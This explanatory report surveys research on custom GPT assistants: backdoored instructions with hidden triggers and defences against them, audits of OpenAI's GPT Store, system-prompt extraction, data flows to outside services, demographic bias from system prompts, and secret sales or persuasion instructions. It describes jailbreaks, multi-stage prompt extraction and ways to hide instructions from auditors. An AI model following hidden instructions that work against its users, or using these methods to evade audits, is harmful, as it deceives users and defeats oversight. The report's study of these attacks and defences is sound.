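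Testers try common tasks rather than a random sample of everything users will type, and a publisher can choose a trigger that common tasks don't contain. A nonsense word, for example, might never come up in ordinary tests, however many are run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a trigger may depend on a date, a language, several turns of conversation or a stored memory that the test environment lacks. Some triggers are easier to find. In Chen and colleagues' comment-writing task, the trigger was the use of Flask, a popular tool for building websites, which a web developer might encounter on the first day.

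### Checking the instructions

Anyone who can read an assistant's instructions can look for a backdoor before the trigger appears. OpenAI checks GPTs before publication, but Zhang and colleagues point out that existing checks mainly screen for harmful content, and the instructions for a backdoored assistant that sorts reviews contain none. They first asked models to judge the purpose of each prompt as a whole, using 198 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store with and without an added backdoor. GPT-4 caught 84.8% of the backdoored prompts but also flagged 25.3% of the clean ones.

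The proposed defence was to check each sentence separately for an intent to manipulate the output under certain conditions. With this check, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected every backdoor, and false alarms fell to 5.8% and 7.7%. Across 3 million custom GPTs, a rate of 5.8% would still mean about 174,000 false alarms. If one GPT in a thousand had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged assistants would have one. Some false alarms are hard to avoid because legitimate assistants also have conditional rules, such as what to do when a customer asks for a refund.

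The perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers worded their backdoor plainly and did not disguise it. When Chen and colleagues later repeated this kind of check with GPT-5.4 as the auditor, it caught Zhang and colleagues' backdoors every time, without false alarms, but missed DarkMind's in 20% of audits. It missed the automatically refined instructions in 60% to 100% of audits, depending on the task and model. Each of these rates comes from only five repetitions. The refining process had also used the target model as its practice auditor, so a different auditor that the publisher could not consult might do better. Still, a check that catches the attacks of 2024 can fail against a publisher who refines instructions against it. Some backdoors may not contain a suspicious rule at all. In *PARASITE*, Pham and Le (2025) tuned shared system prompts to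 produce wrong answers only on chosen questions, with partial success on commercial models.

Chen and colleagues suggest extracting every conditional rule from an assistant's instructions and running paired tests with and without each condition. They have not tested the idea, but it is promising because it would narrow an unknown trigger to a list of candidates. OpenAI could do this for Review Sorter, but Omar can't because he doesn't have the instructions.

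### Neutralising them

For people in Omar's position, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding text before each input that tells the model to ignore the special instructions and do only the stated task. This needs almost no extra resources, and accuracy on clean inputs held up in most cases. But against a word trigger on GPT-3.5, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%. Against a meaning trigger, they report that the average success rate fell from 98.0% to 61.7% on the models other than GPT-4. In their main results, however, those models have success rates of 49% to 87.5% in the same setting before any defence. That range is inconsistent with a starting average of 98.0%, so the real improvement is unclear.

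The test also favoured the defence, because the added text referred to the backdoor by its label in the prompt, which a real user would not know. More fundamentally, a user's request to disregard the builder should be less effective on models that better follow the ranking that puts builders above users.

A later defence, *SLIP* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), adds text that, rather than asking the model to disobey, makes it pick out several key phrases from the input and score how strongly each one points to each possible answer. A trigger tends to get an extreme score, so the model discards the outliers and averages the rest. With a few worked examples, *SLIP* cut the average attack success rate across four attacks and three models from 90.2% to 25.1%, and accuracy on clean inputs rose from 84.0% to 87.2%. Without the examples, the attack success rate was lower still, at 21.1%, but accuracy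 fell to 75.3%.

Omar could use this method because his assistant has only two possible answers. Even so, roughly one in four triggered reviews would still go to the wrong pile. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is mainly limited to tasks with a fixed set of answers, so someone who wants a travel plan or a summary would need a different defence.

### What is known of real assistants

None of these experiments shows how many public assistants contain a backdoor. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, getting 98.8% of 10,000 real custom GPTs to reveal their instructions. They report findings on leaked instructions, copying and data collection, but do not report searching for triggers. The next section covers how many misused assistants other audits found.

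Their result suggests that outsiders could look for backdoors without OpenAI's help by extracting an assistant's instructions and checking them for conditions unrelated to its job. A dishonest publisher might respond by telling the assistant to leave out the incriminating line, but OpenAI could still find it in the original text, which it stores.

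## What audits of OpenAI's GPT Store found

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, opened a public store for them two months later, and is now retiring them in favour of plugins. Several research teams have audited the store. One judged that 0.27% of GPTs openly offered something OpenAI's rules forbid. Another pressed GPTs to reveal their instructions, and 98.8% of those it tested did. None of these audits measured how many GPTs secretly work against the people who use them.

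### The store fills up

Users had created over 3 million GPTs by the time the store opened, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. Most stayed private or were shared only by link. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) put the number of public GPTs at more than 330,000 in March 2024.

GPT publishers had to verify a name or website and follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI set up human and automated review, and users could report GPTs. Even so, *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPTs that broke the policies appeared within two days of the launch. In March 2024, The Decoder found political chatbots still available, and when asked, OpenAI described the same review system. The OECD's *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024) records other complaints from that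 month, including copyright infringement, help with academic cheating and GPTs meant to bypass the model's safety limits.

News reports like these could show that the review missed some GPTs, but not how many. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) included a manual check of 1,000 GPTs, and Shen and colleagues put the number of misused ones at eight. One of the published examples of a violation is a chatbot called Anti-Communist GPT, which broke the rules because of its political subject, although users could tell its opinions from its name.

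### GPTs that break the rules

Shen and colleagues conducted the largest audit. The store's home page showed only about 200 GPTs, so they searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words, repeating the search every two weeks from March to October 2024. This yielded 755,297 GPTs. A language model scored the GPTs against OpenAI's policies, and human reviewers checked the results. They identified 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders, or 0.27% of the total collected.

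The team had to judge each GPT by its name, description and suggested opening questions, because OpenAI shows the instructions only to the builder. This method finds publishers who advertise what they are doing. In the paper's example, one of the suggested questions is about avoiding tax, so a person who opens that GPT can see what it offers and is hardly being deceived. The method would miss a GPT with a respectable description and a bad instruction.

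The definition of misuse also leaves a lot out. It covers 11 kinds of forbidden content or activity, such as fraud, hate speech and political lobbying. The team dropped legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on them had become unclear. Favouring one company's products is not on the list, so the 0.27% does not measure how many GPTs do that.

The team also looked for hidden intentions by checking the web domains associated with every GPT against VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many security companies. The check found 50 malicious domains across 446 GPTs, or about 0.06% of the total. VirusTotal labelled 33 of the domains as phishing (imitating a trustworthy site to steal information) and 28 as malware, with some labelled as both. Some of these GPTs posed as legitimate services such as new trading platforms, and some used redirection to send users somewhere other than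 the visible link. These 446 GPTs are much closer to the problem of hidden instructions than the tax adviser is. But the check only catches domains that a security company has already flagged, and it can't detect a GPT that does harm only through what it writes.

About 80% of the 2,051 GPTs relied on words alone, without any tools. Those that called an outside service were more likely to answer inappropriate questions, with an answer rate 22.81% higher on average in the illegal activity category. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the outside service making it easier to bring in inappropriate content that the model might have refused to write itself.

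### GPTs that give way under pressure

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues at Macquarie University took a random 5% sample from a catalogue of 349,000 GPTs and found 14,904 of the sampled GPTs still available. An automated tool sent each of these prepared prompts designed to get past its restrictions. Some of the seven tests covered an attack technique, such as drawing the GPT into a role-play, and others covered a harmful output, such as a phishing message or malicious code.

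Role-play worked on 96.51% of the GPTs. The team got phishing content from 91.22% and succeeded with social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, on 80.08%. They conclude that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. Their finding that 31.36% of GPTs failed all seven tests is doubtful. For one of the seven, a prompt that tells the model to do everything asked of it, they report a failure rate of at most 19.27%, even in the categories they single out as prone to it. Both figures can be true only if the team counted failures differently for each.

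In these tests the attacker is the user. If Omar could talk Review Sorter into writing a phishing email, the email could harm its recipient, but it would not mean that Review Sorter was cheating Omar. The builder is also not always responsible for the weakness. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same prompts to eight of OpenAI's own models, which were generally safer than the custom GPTs but were still vulnerable to some attacks, including role-play and requests for malicious code. *Inherited GPT Policy Violations*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue, describes research that traces policy violations by custom GPTs to weaknesses in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

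Popular GPTs were not reliably safer than unpopular ones. Depending on the attack, the failure rate ranged from 0.63% to 99.25% among the most popular 35% of GPTs and from 1.87% to 98.19% among the least popular 35%.

A GPT that is easily manipulated can put an honest user at risk when it reads a third party's text. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*. They tried to make GPTs misuse tools such as web search and code execution, attacking through web pages and uploaded files as well as the chat box. They also rebuilt some popular GPTs with warnings added to the instructions and report that the warnings were an effective defence.

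### One assistant, three audits

If Review Sorter, the assistant that files complaints about Brightwell kettles as praise, had been in the store during these audits, Shen and colleagues would have read its harmless description and looked no further. Ogundoyin and colleagues would very likely have counted it as vulnerable, along with an honest review sorter. Wei and colleagues would probably have extracted the sentence about Brightwell, but they weren't looking for anything that would have singled it out.

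The table sets the main results of these three teams side by side.

| What the researchers counted | GPTs examined | Share | Who has to do something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description or opening questions break OpenAI's policies | 755,297 | 0.27% | The publisher |
| Associated with a web domain flagged as malicious | 755,297 | 0.06% | The publisher |
| Gives way to a role-play prompt | 14,904 | 96.5% | The user |
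| Reveals its instructions | 10,000 | 98.8% | The user, if anyone |
| Sends users' queries to an outside service | 1,568 with such services | 47% | Nobody, necessarily |
| Collects personal data it does not need | 1,568 with such services | 0.5% | The publisher, perhaps through carelessness |

The high rates reflect what a determined user could do to almost any GPT, and they would be about as high if every publisher were honest. The low rates are better evidence about publishers, but they include only the misconduct each method could detect.

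### Leaked instructions

Wei and colleagues tried to extract GPTs' instructions in three stages. They first asked for the text openly. If a GPT refused, they disguised the request as another task. With the most guarded GPTs, they asked over several turns what the assistant did and how, then had it help write an equivalent set of instructions. This last stage recovered about half of the instructions the first two had missed. Because a model may paraphrase its instructions or make some up, the team repeated the attempts and checked whether the results agreed.

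Other teams also obtained the instructions of most GPTs they tested. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the 10,000 most popular GPTs and found that nearly 90% of system prompts were easy to obtain. The Macquarie figure is about 92%. Wu, Wu and Zheng got the instructions of over 80% of the top-ranked GPTs they attacked, and the contents of custom tools and uploaded files every time they tried. The teams used different attacks on different samples, so the lower figure in the latest study does not show that GPTs had become more secure. Popular GPTs may have had more careful builders.

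All of these papers treat leaking as a vulnerability. It is one for builders, who can spend weeks refining instructions and lose them to a competitor in a single conversation. *A First Look at GPT Apps* reports considerable plagiarism and duplication. Wei and colleagues found 119 pairs of GPTs with nearly identical instructions or tool settings, including two pairs in which different builders used identical instructions.

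The same weakness helped users, because it let outside auditors read the instructions. If researchers searched the instructions of 10,000 randomly chosen GPTs for a preference for some brand and found none, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in every 10,000 GPTs had such a preference written in plain words. Wei and colleagues already had most of the material for such a search.

Attempts to stop GPTs from leaking their instructions make such a search harder. Many builders add a sentence telling the GPT to keep its instructions confidential, but this does little. Basic attacks still worked on 77.5% of the GPTs that had some defence. Longer defences that included examples of requests to refuse worked better. Ogundoyin and colleagues advise builders to keep sensitive material on an outside server that the GPT contacts when needed. This is sound advice for protecting a trade secret,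 but a dishonest publisher could hide a list of favoured hotels in the same way. An auditor who extracted the instructions would then learn only that the GPT contacts a server.

OpenAI could let approved researchers search the original instructions in confidence, which would allow audits while keeping the instructions secret from competitors.

### Where users' data goes

A GPT's builder can't read users' conversations with it, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. But a builder can give a GPT "actions", which connect it to an outside service that may belong to the builder or to another company. The GPT may then send that service relevant parts of what the user types.

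Wei and colleagues found 1,568 GPTs in their sample that used outside services, and 738 of them collected users' queries. This is often unavoidable, since a flight search requires a destination. But people may type more than the task requires, and a traveller who mentions an illness while asking about flights may send that to the airline's server too. Eight GPTs collected personal information, such as email addresses, that their stated purpose did not require.

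In a larger study of the same question, *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs. These had 44,102 parameters, the slots in which a GPT passes information to an outside service. That is about eight per GPT, which is a lot for a user to keep track of, and a GPT's public listing doesn't have to explain them.

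OpenAI leaves users mostly responsible for protecting the data that GPTs send to outside services. ChatGPT may ask for approval before sending the data, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of action. But OpenAI states that it "does not audit or control how those services use or store your data" and advises people to use only GPTs whose services they trust. A GPT with public actions must link to a valid privacy policy, but neither the policy nor the approval prompt lets users verify that the service keeps its promises.

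### What OpenAI's review caught

OpenAI now describes its checks more modestly than it did at the launch. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* says a GPT "may be checked automatically" before its builder shares it more widely or publishes it. The builder of a blocked GPT can change it and try again, or appeal if that option is available. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* adds the builder can't edit the GPT while the appeal is pending.

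The best test of this system came on 11 September 2024, when Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs that they considered to violate its policies. Two weeks later 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, and others followed gradually. It was the largest removal of misused GPTs that the team had seen. OpenAI evidently agreed with most of the list and could act quickly once it had the names. But its own review had let through more than a thousand GPTs that outsiders could identify from public listings, with less information than OpenAI has. The review probably did no better at catching GPTs that hid harmful instructions behind an innocent description.

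Five builders recreated GPTs that OpenAI had taken down, and in November the team reported another 247. Builders can also change an approved GPT by editing a draft and selecting "Update" to publish the changes, and OpenAI mentions no new check at that point. If there is none, a builder could get a harmless version approved and add the hidden instruction afterwards.

The review has also frustrated builders who say they follow the rules. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Our GPT gets randomly published without needing review, and suddenly requires review*, one describes a GPT that directs people to recognised mental health resources. OpenAI refused to publish it, saying it offered personalised mental health support, and rejected each appeal for the same reason. This is only the builder's account, but a reviewer who judges a GPT by its subject will tend to block honest assistants on sensitive topics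 and approve dishonest ones on ordinary topics such as kettles.

User reports can't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* asks people who report a GPT to give its name or link and explain what happened. Someone who has received hateful text or a suspicious link can do that, but Omar can't because he hasn't noticed anything wrong.

Organisations can also block GPTs made by outsiders, or allow only those that the workspace's owner has approved, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. But an owner who approves an outsider's GPT does so without seeing its instructions, unless the publisher supplies them.

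### The move to plugins

Custom GPTs themselves replaced an earlier OpenAI product, also called plugins. The change annoyed some of the developers Gizmodo quoted at the time.

OpenAI announced the change to large customers on 11 September 2026 in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). People with personal accounts had already lost the ability to create GPTs. A forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quotes that rule from OpenAI's help pages as of 18 August. Most Enterprise customers lost the ability on 26 October, and their existing GPTs are due to stop working on 11 December. Customers with an approved deferral have until 11 February 2027. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have the same deadline and can still create GPTs. Schools, universities and people with personal accounts have to follow the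 notices OpenAI sends them.

A GPT's creator or a workspace administrator can migrate it to a plugin. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the published instructions and uploaded files can move, but unpublished drafts don't. Pickaxe, which sells a competing product, says that the instructions become a skill inside the plugin and that connected apps come along, but that builders have to rebuild custom actions separately. So the builder has to revisit the connections through which data can leave, but the text that shapes the advice can move unchanged.

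Whether anyone reviews that text again seems to depend on where the plugin goes. A new workspace plugin starts private, and OpenAI tells its creator to review and test it before sharing it with colleagues, but describes no check of its own at that stage. An old scoring rule or product preference could therefore pass into the new format unread, particularly if an administrator is migrating many GPTs before the deadline. But an administrator who does read the instructions has a rare chance to learn what colleagues have been relying on.

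The public directory has stricter rules. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, automated scans of a plugin's skills must finish successfully before a publisher can submit it, and a review team must then approve it. Changed skills need a new upload, new checks and a new review, which would close the gap that updates to a live GPT seem to have left. However, changes to a connected server can go live after automated checks alone.

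Turning a GPT into a plugin also changes when its instructions take effect. Omar had to open Review Sorter or call it up by name before its instructions took effect, and GPTs did not use saved memories. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically whenever it seems relevant to a request, and an administrator can install one for a whole workspace. If Review Sorter's publisher turned it into a plugin and Omar's shop installed it, the rule about Brightwell kettles could apply when a colleague who had never heard of Review Sorter asked in an ordinary chat what customers thought of the kettles.

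## Demographic details in the system prompt and biased answers

Instructions passed unread from a custom GPT into a plugin may say who its users are, for example students or nurses. This can change how the model describes other people and whose case it puts first. Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating a user's identity has more effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They concluded that it does, but their comparison changed the wording as well as the placement.

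### Describing one group to another

The researchers tested a large and a small model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. All six are now old. The researchers chose 50 descriptors, such as "Black", "socialist" and "union leader", mostly from the kinds of personal data that European Union law specially protects. They told the model that the user belonged to one of these groups and asked it for 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Repeating this for users from every group gave 2,500 descriptions per model for each way of stating the user's identity. A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

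This experiment looked for representational bias, the kind that involves stereotypes. The researchers scored how negatively a model described each group to different audiences, and defined the bias for that group as the highest score minus the lowest. For example, if a description of socialists scores 0.10 when the user is a socialist, 0.55 when the user is a conservative, and somewhere in between for every other audience, the bias for socialists is 0.45. The researchers averaged this figure over all the described groups, once with the user's identity in the system prompt and once with it in the user's message, and subtracted the second average from the first.

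A positive number in the table means that descriptions varied more between audiences when the system prompt named the audience.

| Provider | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The system prompt produced a wider range than the user's message in five of the six models, and the difference was larger in the bigger model of each pair. When Neumann and colleagues hinted at the identity through tastes, habits and values, the difference shrank to 0.166 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the user's message produced the wider range for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

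The measure reflects how much the audience matters but not whether the descriptions are harsher overall, since a system prompt that made every description equally hostile would score zero. The paper's statement that system prompts led to more negative descriptions must therefore rest on its charts of individual scores, which do look darker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the measure uses only the highest and lowest of 50 audiences for each described group, one odd answer can also widen the range.

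For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku's system prompt identified the user as Christian, its description of heterosexual people referred to "God's design for human relationships". When the user's message gave the same identity, the description was secular. Users who had typed "I am a Christian" themselves could guess why an answer sounded religious, but they have no such clue when a builder has filled in their identity, perhaps wrongly.

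### Ranking people who need help

The team looked for allocative bias, the kind that affects who gets what, using 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, disaster relief and education. In each scenario, the model had to rank four cases by priority. All four started from the same description, and the team then made each one more pressing or more deserving in one respect. In the organ transplant scenario, patient A was in critical condition, B had an excellent match, C had waited longer than usual and D had little support for recovery.

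Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt described the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. To compare such lists, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of cases and asks whether both lists put them in the same order. With no ties, the formula is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four patients make six pairs. The two lists differ only in the order of B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical lists score 1 and reversed lists score −1. Swapping two neighbours is the smallest possible change, so 0.67 is the highest score for two different lists of four.

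Neumann and colleagues first compared each ranking with the one the model gave without any information about the user. Stating an identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from this baseline than stating it in the user's message, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the identity was hinted at instead, the larger models' rankings moved further if the hint was in the user's message. The researchers also compared the two placements directly, because two rankings can be equally far from the baseline and still differ from each other. If the baseline is A, B, C, D, then B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C each have a similarity of 0.67 to it but only 0.33 to each other.

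These results show that a fact about the user can change how an assistant ranks people who need help. They don't show that any group gets less help, because only the user had a stated identity. If an assistant ranks patient C above patient B for a Black doctor, patient B could be of any race. Demonstrating allocative bias in the strict sense would require varying the patients' identities or giving the user a stake in the result.

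It is also unclear how much of the change is noise. The model ranked each scenario only once for each identity and placement, at the setting that makes its output least random. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) caution in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that even this setting does not guarantee the same answer twice. The scenarios were also designed to be close calls. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 models and found that bias appeared when the seriousness of an incident was unclear and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. The user's identity might therefore matter less on a real transplant list, although real lists have close calls too.

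### Was it the place or the wording?

When the identity was in the user's message, the message began with a plain statement such as "I am a socialist", and the system prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant. When the identity was in the system prompt, the prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The same instruction accompanied the hints about tastes and habits. Because the two conditions differed in both the location of the identity and the instructions to the model, the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

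The extra instruction could explain much of the result. When the system prompt gave the identity, Gemini's answer about the transplant imitated Black American speech, and some models wrote as if they belonged to the group. One answer began "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". The scores also fit this explanation, since they varied mainly with the audience when the system prompt named the audience, and mainly with the group described when the user named the audience. A model that interpreted the instruction as a request to speak for the audience would produce that pattern wherever the instruction appeared.

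Builders who name an audience often ask the model to suit it, so the paper's combination of the two is realistic. The result is good evidence about that kind of system prompt. The paper's title, *Position is Power*, suggests that position alone causes bias, but the result is weak evidence for that.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) later compared the system prompt and the user's message more fairly. It stated the user's gender, race or age in nearly the same words in both, such as "The user is female" and "I am female", and did not tell the models to stay true to anything. The researchers put 1,666 questions to seven models and collected over 10 million answers. Across 24 combinations of task and characteristic, an explicit statement in the user's message produced significantly different results between groups in 20, more than any other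 method. A name in the system prompt did so in one. Weeber and colleagues conclude that the user's message has the stronger effect and note that this contradicts the earlier paper.

They suggest two reasons: the user's message comes later in the text, and a model may treat a user who volunteers an identity as asking for a tailored answer. But their tasks were different, and most called for a yes, a no or a number, which leaves little room for the changes of tone that the sentiment scores picked up. Their models were also old, and GPT-4o mini was the only one that both teams tested. It was the one model for which the placement of an explicit identity made almost no difference in the first study's descriptions, so the two studies hardly conflict on it.

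Both studies show that a demographic detail can change answers whether it appears inside or outside the system prompt. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the system prompt is the more dangerous place for it.

### Newer models

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. They put a description of the user's political type in the system prompt, asked for an opinion on a news item, and had other models score the answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All 13 shifted towards the politics they inferred from the description. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted the most, by up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning users and 7 to the left for left-leaning ones. For two of the models, the team also tried putting the description in the user's message instead, and the effect remained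 significant.

The shift can be hard to spot. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38% when the user had stated an opinion, but only to 30% when the model knew just the user's identity, so more of the shifted answers still looked balanced. The system prompt also told the models not to mention the user's social category. A builder might add such an instruction out of politeness, but it would remove the most obvious sign that the category had affected the answer.

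Deployed assistants also respond to what users reveal in ordinary conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, varying only the user's politics. On abortion, Claude stated a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else, while GPT adjusted its position to suit every user. Since the users disclosed their politics themselves, the study is evidence of how assistants respond to a user's identity, not to hidden prompts.

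A large test, by contrast, found no clear effect. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The files differed only in the applicant's or patient's name, which signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Earlier name-swap studies had often found a bias. For instance, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews one in which Black women got the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates.

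The newer result is encouraging for models that screen applicants with a bare prompt, but it is less informative about an assistant that has been told who its user is. A name in an applicant's file is a weak demographic signal, and nothing in those prompts encouraged the model to adapt to it. The test could also have missed small effects.

### How one prompt passes bias to another

Suppose a college writes a career-advice prompt that says the user is 20 years old. A job centre copies it for its own website and overlooks that line. Ruth, a 58-year-old bookkeeper, asks what salary she should request. In tests by Weeber and colleagues, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users when the prompt stated their age. If the job centre's model behaves the same way, the leftover line could cost Ruth money. She has no reason to mention her age, and the answer will look like ordinary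 advice.

The line accurately described the college's own students, but as people copy a template more often, its description will be wrong for more audiences.

A provider's default prompt can have the same effect on a larger scale. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that use a language model to interpret the user's request, and found that their default system prompts added demographic associations to neutral requests. Removing the prompts made demographic terms much rarer, and the model's internal representation stayed about as close to the original request as before. Builders who keep the default prompt pass those associations on to their users.

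Personas can also bias a model's answers. A persona is an identity that the prompt gives to the model or the user, such as "a concerned mother". *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that giving a model a persona can make its reasoning worse in stereotypical ways. The builder writes two or three words, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that these stereotypes differ between models, so a persona that caused no problems on one model may cause them on another.

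The persona can also set the model's starting position. When Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas, the persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in the answers' political leaning. It barely changed how far a user's identity or opinion could then move the model. A builder who uses a neutral persona to protect against bias may therefore change only that starting position.

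Naming the audience for a piece of writing raises a similar problem. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o and two other models to write persuasive messages for particular demographic groups and found that stereotypes could appear and intensify. Detailed personas are not necessarily safer than short ones, especially if a model writes them. Weeber and colleagues cite research in which model-written personas contained excessive racial markers and culturally coded language. Neumann and colleagues had GPT-4o draft their hints and then reviewed them by hand, but the hints still included the stereotype of white people who follow darts and Formula 1.

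### Auditing a prompt by swapping identities

A counterfactual audit repeats a request with one detail changed and compares the answers. Builders are well placed to run one because they control the system prompt and can see which line to vary, unlike someone looking for an unknown trigger in an assistant someone else built.

The job centre could start with 30 real questions from its visitors. It could test each question with the line about a 20-year-old, with two other ages, with no age, and with an irrelevant detail such as a liking for gardening, because any extra sentence may change the output a little. Running each version of each question ten times would give 1,500 answers. The job centre could then compare the differences between ages with the differences between repetitions of the same prompt. If the suggested salary varies by $2,000 between repetitions, a single $1,500 difference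 between ages is weak evidence of bias, but a $1,500 difference between averages over many repetitions would be a reason to act.

Salaries and yes-or-no answers are easy to compare. For longer advice, someone has to judge pairs of answers, preferably without knowing which identity was in the prompt for each answer. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models discuss international conflicts, sorted such pairs into four outcomes: a shift in favour of the user's side, a shift against it, a difference with no direction, and no difference. The job centre could use a similar scheme to record whether an answer was more or less ambitious, so that rewording alone wouldn't count as bias.

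The set of questions should include close decisions, such as whether Ruth should apply for a job one grade above her own, because Guey and colleagues found bias mainly in ambiguous cases. The model also needs a way to decline. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit in which removing the "don't know" option turned abstentions into confident stereotyped choices. Neumann and colleagues had told their models not to refuse, which may have had a similar effect.

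Each version of an application should go to the model as a separate request. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side under different names, the models returned a tie every time and, when asked afterwards, usually identified the comparison as a test of fairness. They also returned ties for applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties were no evidence about the effect of race. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference Vohra and Ravikiran measured, so an auditor has to shuffle the order if the assistant ranks people.

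The job centre should also signal identity in more than one way. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels on GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. An audit using only one of these cues would have found an effect in a different direction from the majority in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. They presented names and labels as a stored memory, which is how an assistant with memory might receive them. To signal age, the job centre could state a number in one version and mention a graduation year in another.

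To find out whether a difference in answers comes from where the demographic identity appears or from the instruction to adapt to it, a builder needs to compare four versions. Two put the identity in the system prompt and two put it in the user's message, with the instruction included in one version of each pair. The 2025 paper lacks this comparison, which a small firm could run on its own prompt in an afternoon.

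An audit may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran guarded against this by planting disparities of known size in their data. Their method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. The job centre could do the same by adding $1,000 to the recorded salaries for one age group and checking whether its analysis detects the difference.

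Some differences in answers will be legitimate. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in many women, so identical medical advice for everyone could be wrong. Where a difference has no such reason, the simplest fix is to replace the identity in the prompt with the need behind it. The college wanted advice for people without work experience, so it could have told the model to ask about experience first. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It found that adding the user's occupation generally reduced demographic differences in the reading level of answers.

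The builder then has to rerun the audit on the repaired prompt, and again whenever the provider changes the model. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion while still accommodating conservatives. Its average position had stayed about the same, so a check of the average alone would have missed the change.

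## Assistants secretly instructed to sell or persuade

An audit of a prompt can show that an instruction changes a model's answers, but not whether those answers affect what people buy or believe. Several research teams have tested this by instructing assistants to promote a product or an opinion and measuring the effect on volunteers. In one shopping experiment, the instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored product. In a political experiment, eight weeks of hidden advocacy barely changed participants' opinions.

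The researchers wrote these instructions themselves, so the results are evidence of what such instructions can do but don't indicate how many public assistants contain them.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 e-book readers in the United States to choose a Kindle book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3. Participants expected to receive the book they chose, but the researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the price instead.

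Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, the software returned the five best-matching books and randomly marked one as sponsored. On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored. Someone unaffected by the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Group | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
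| Search placement | At the top of each page of results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Shown first by the chatbot, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
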